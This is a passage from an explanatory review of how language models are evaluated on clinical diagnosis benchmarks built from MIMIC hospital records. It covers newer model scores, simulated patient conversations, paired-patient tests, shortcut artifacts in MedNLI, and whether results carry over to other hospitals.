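Extra information often made diagnoses less accurate. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis was 21.6 percentage points higher when it was given only the history and laboratory results than when it was given everything. Presenting the same facts in a different order changed that accuracy by up to 18 points. Ordinary questions about a chart would not have revealed these weaknesses.

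The simulation program can return only what the hospital recorded, a flaw that is hard to avoid. *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) notes that not every test is available for every patient. If a model requests a sensible scan that the doctors didn't order, the program reports only that it is unavailable. The available tests can also be a clue to what the doctors suspected. If the record contains a detailed scan of the bile ducts, they probably suspected a problem there.

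#### What newer models achieve

These results are now out of date. In November 2026, some of the same researchers tested newer models for *MIMIC-Note-Extract*. They repeated the version that supplies all the information and built a larger test in which the model requests information. The larger test has 10,000 patients and 19 conditions, including heart attacks, pneumonia and urinary infections.

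| Model | All information supplied, 4 conditions (%) | Model requests information, 19 conditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | 90.4 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3.6 35B, with reasoning | 89.3 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.7 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, high reasoning | 88.6 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, minimal reasoning | 87.4 | 81.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.7 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 82.0 | 51.3 |

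When given all the information, most of these models score about as well as the four doctors did in 2024. The comparison is rough because the doctors saw only 80 patients, and appendicitis, the easiest of the four diagnoses, made up a quarter of their cases but 40% of the full set. Still, the gap of 16 to 25 points between models and doctors has mostly closed, and these are mainly small or fast models rather than the strongest on sale.

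The newer models' test requests are also more appropriate. Gemini 3.5 Flash requested a scan for 98% of patients with appendicitis, pneumonia or one of four other conditions for which imaging is decisive. It used the tool for heart tracings and similar studies in 99.6% of heart attack cases, but in only 2% to 8% of cases of abdominal and skin conditions. More requests didn't always lead to more accurate diagnoses. With more reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made about half as many requests (3.7 per patient instead of 7.2) and was slightly more accurate.

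However, the new test is easier than Hager and colleagues' original in two respects. The model chooses from a list of 19 possible conditions, and the test includes only patients whose records contain enough evidence for a diagnosis, such as a heart tracing for a heart attack. Doctors in an emergency department have no such list, and some of their patients never get a clear diagnosis. The histories and examination findings still come from discharge summaries, which can contain hindsight. A score of 88% is good evidence that a model can choose among common diagnoses when the records support one, but it doesn't estimate how often the model would be right about unselected emergency patients.

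### Testing the conversation

In both tests, the model receives a history that a doctor has already taken. Patients forget details, leave them out or describe them vaguely, so taking a good history is a skill in itself.

In *MTDiag*, the model being tested is given only the patient's main complaint and has to ask about the rest. A second language model plays the patient, but it can answer only with sentences prepared in advance from the record, so it can't invent symptoms. The dataset includes 68,346 MIMIC-IV patients, of whom 49,440 went home from the emergency department and 18,906 were admitted to the hospital. It also has 1.3 million synthetic patients and 415 published case reports, many of them about rare diseases.

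In one example, a patient with a three-week headache has giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness. A good examiner asks about a tender scalp, pain when chewing and changes in vision, while a poor one asks about stress and screen time and diagnoses a tension headache.

The developers propose measures that capture this difference. A "reliability score" counts a correct diagnosis only if the model also asked about enough of the relevant symptoms, which rules out most lucky guesses. Another measure separates harmful mistakes, such as delaying urgent care, from less serious ones. The developers haven't yet published scores for any model, so it isn't yet known how well these measures agree with doctors' judgement.

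The choice of patients also limits what *MTDiag* can measure. It is meant to cover people who might plausibly have asked a chatbot instead, so it leaves out anyone who came by ambulance or reported pain above 8 out of 10. Among patients admitted to the hospital, it includes only those with at least one emergency department diagnosis that matched a final one. This avoids penalizing a model for missing what later tests revealed, but it also excludes patients whose illness the emergency doctors missed completely, for whom a second opinion would be most valuable.

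### Testing pairs of patients

A model can recognise textbook cases without understanding which details matter. *SUP-MIMIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this weakness with pairs of intensive care patients. The model receives 448 measurements and other facts about each patient, with clinical measurements taken from the first 24 hours, and answers yes or no to whether the patient has a particular disease. The test covers 200 diseases.

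The first task pairs two similar patients, only one of whom has the disease. The second pairs two very different patients who both have it. Yu and colleagues measured similarity using the 20 facts that best predicted each disease. They counted a pair as correct only if the model was right about both patients. A model that always answers no would therefore get half of the individual answers right in the first task but none of the pairs.

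The table shows four of the 13 models, in per cent. The last row shows what tossing a coin would achieve on average.

| | Single patients | Similar patients, each answer | Similar patients, both right | Different patients, each answer | Different patients, both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48 | 68 | 37 | 52 | 30 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 52 | 60 | 33 | 51 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27 | 57 | 31 | 41 | 28 |
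| Mistral-7B | 26 | 49 | 30 | 16 | 28 |
| Coin toss | 50 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shortcuts and tend to miss disease. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly classified 50% of patients who had the disease in question and 85% of those who didn't.

But the results are so poor that they cast doubt on the test. Eleven of the 13 models did worse than a coin toss on single patients. Some questions may be unanswerable, since the diseases include sleep disorders and wear in the neck bones, which doctors can't diagnose from blood tests and vital signs. The labels are billing codes, which are often incomplete. Three physicians on the research team judged the measurements sufficient for reliable diagnosis, but the published examples suggest otherwise.

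Other questions seem to include the answer in their input. In one example, the model was asked about cerebrovascular disease, and its explanation cites an input field that already recorded the condition.

The published numbers also contain errors. Mistral-7B is reported to have got both patients right in 28% of the "different" pairs but only 16% of its individual answers right, which is impossible unless the two figures come from different sets of pairs. The formula for the overall robustness score combines the pair results, but the published values match the individual answers instead. For GPT-4o, the formula gives 0.16 rather than the published 0.29. Pairing patients is a good idea that other developers could adopt, but these scores are weak evidence about any model's clinical ability.

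### Answering without reading the note

Models can also take shortcuts by using patterns in how people wrote the questions. To build MedNLI, doctors read a sentence from a MIMIC-III note and wrote one statement that was definitely true of the patient, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A model is given the sentence and one of the statements, and has to identify which of the three kinds it is.

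Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, trained a simple program on the statements alone. Without the sentences from the notes, it should have been right only about a third of the time. It did much better because the doctors who wrote the statements had habits that hinted at the answers. For example, their false statements often denied a problem or described the patient as healthy. Models scored lower on a subset from which the researchers had removed the items that were easiest to guess.

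A high MedNLI score therefore partly measures how well a model has learned these habits. EHRNoteQA's multiple-choice format has a similar weakness, since models could answer more than half of its questions without seeing the notes.

### Would the results hold at another hospital?

Every MIMIC patient went to the same hospital in Boston. A model might do worse elsewhere or on newer records because the patients have different illnesses, medicine has changed, or the staff write notes differently.

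MIMIC-IV's discharge summaries end in about 2019, so they contain no patients with COVID-19 and no drugs introduced since then. Local practice may also affect scores. Hager and colleagues could use American guidelines throughout, but they suggest that different guidelines may be one reason the German doctors scored slightly lower than the American doctors.

Writing style can affect a model's performance. The German doctors didn't know some American abbreviations, so Hager and colleagues wrote them out in full. The models did worse when given the same expanded text, even though the change added no medical difficulty and should have made the notes easier to read. A hospital whose notes look different from MIMIC's can't assume it will get the same results, even if its patients are similar. Its notes will also contain real names and dates where MIMIC-IV has underscores.

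The older reading program DocReader scored much lower on MIMIC-III notes than on the notes it was trained on, even when the questions followed familiar templates. But it was trained on a single collection of notes, so it was more likely than a general model to do poorly on others.

Some newer studies use records from more than one source. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* develops and tests models on notes from MIMIC-IV and the University of Minnesota, covering heart, liver and hormonal diseases. *MedGuideX* (2026) tests models on the patient cases used by Hager and colleagues and on 1,000 emergency department records from another dataset, ER-Reason.

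Testing on two sources is better than testing on one, but it doesn't necessarily show how much the hospital affects the score. In *MedGuideX*, the MIMIC patients all have one of four abdominal conditions, while the ER-Reason records cover emergency diagnoses in general and can include the discharge summary. If a model scored 20 points lower on one source, the diseases, the documents or the hospital could explain the difference. To separate these effects, researchers would need to select patients by the same rules at both hospitals, ask the same questions and use the same judge.

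Privacy makes this difficult, but Alaa and colleagues suggest that a hospital could run the same models on a public test and a matching set of its own cases, then publish only how closely the results agree. Patient records would stay in the hospital, and developers would learn where their test works.

### Is a flawed test still good enough to compare models?

Defenders of imperfect tests often argue that the ranking is still fair because every model faces the same flaws. Alaa and colleagues criticise current benchmarks but still expect them to remain the easiest way to evaluate new models.

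This defence holds only if teams run the same test, and those using MIMIC often don't. Several different tests now use Hager and colleagues' 2,400 patients. *BRIDGE* supplies the history, examination and scan reports and asks the model to choose among the four conditions, so guessing would score about 25%. *MedGuideX* supplies all the information and uses an LLM judge to mark a free-text answer. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets the model request tests, but it notes that OASST wasn't given a list of possible diagnoses or available tests in the original study. A ranking that mixes scores from these papers would partly reflect differences in the tests' rules.

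Even under identical rules, a model's rank on an exam may not predict its rank on real cases. In the MedQA experiment, the Spearman correlation between seven models' exam scores and their scores on real cases is about −0.03. Leaving out GPT-4, which has many missing answers, raises it only to about 0.13. The experiment therefore doesn't support using the exam to choose the best model for real notes, but seven models are far too few to settle the question, since a true correlation as high as 0.7 could produce this result by chance.

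The *MIMIC-Note-Extract* results allow a similar check on MIMIC data. The correlation between models' scores when they had all the information and their scores when they had to request it is 0.36. Qwen3.6 without reasoning ranked first on the first test and fourth on the second. Some of this difference in ranking is chance, because the top scores are close together, and the two tests also cover different conditions. Qwen3.5 2B scored lowest on both.

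The model was 8 points behind the best model in the test that supplied all the information, and 37 points behind in the test where it had to request information. Nearly a third of its requests were repeats or went over the limit. A hospital with modest computers might accept an 8-point loss in exchange for a model that is cheap to run. But if it wanted the model to help decide which medical tests to order, that choice would be a bad mistake, even though the first test had ranked the model correctly.
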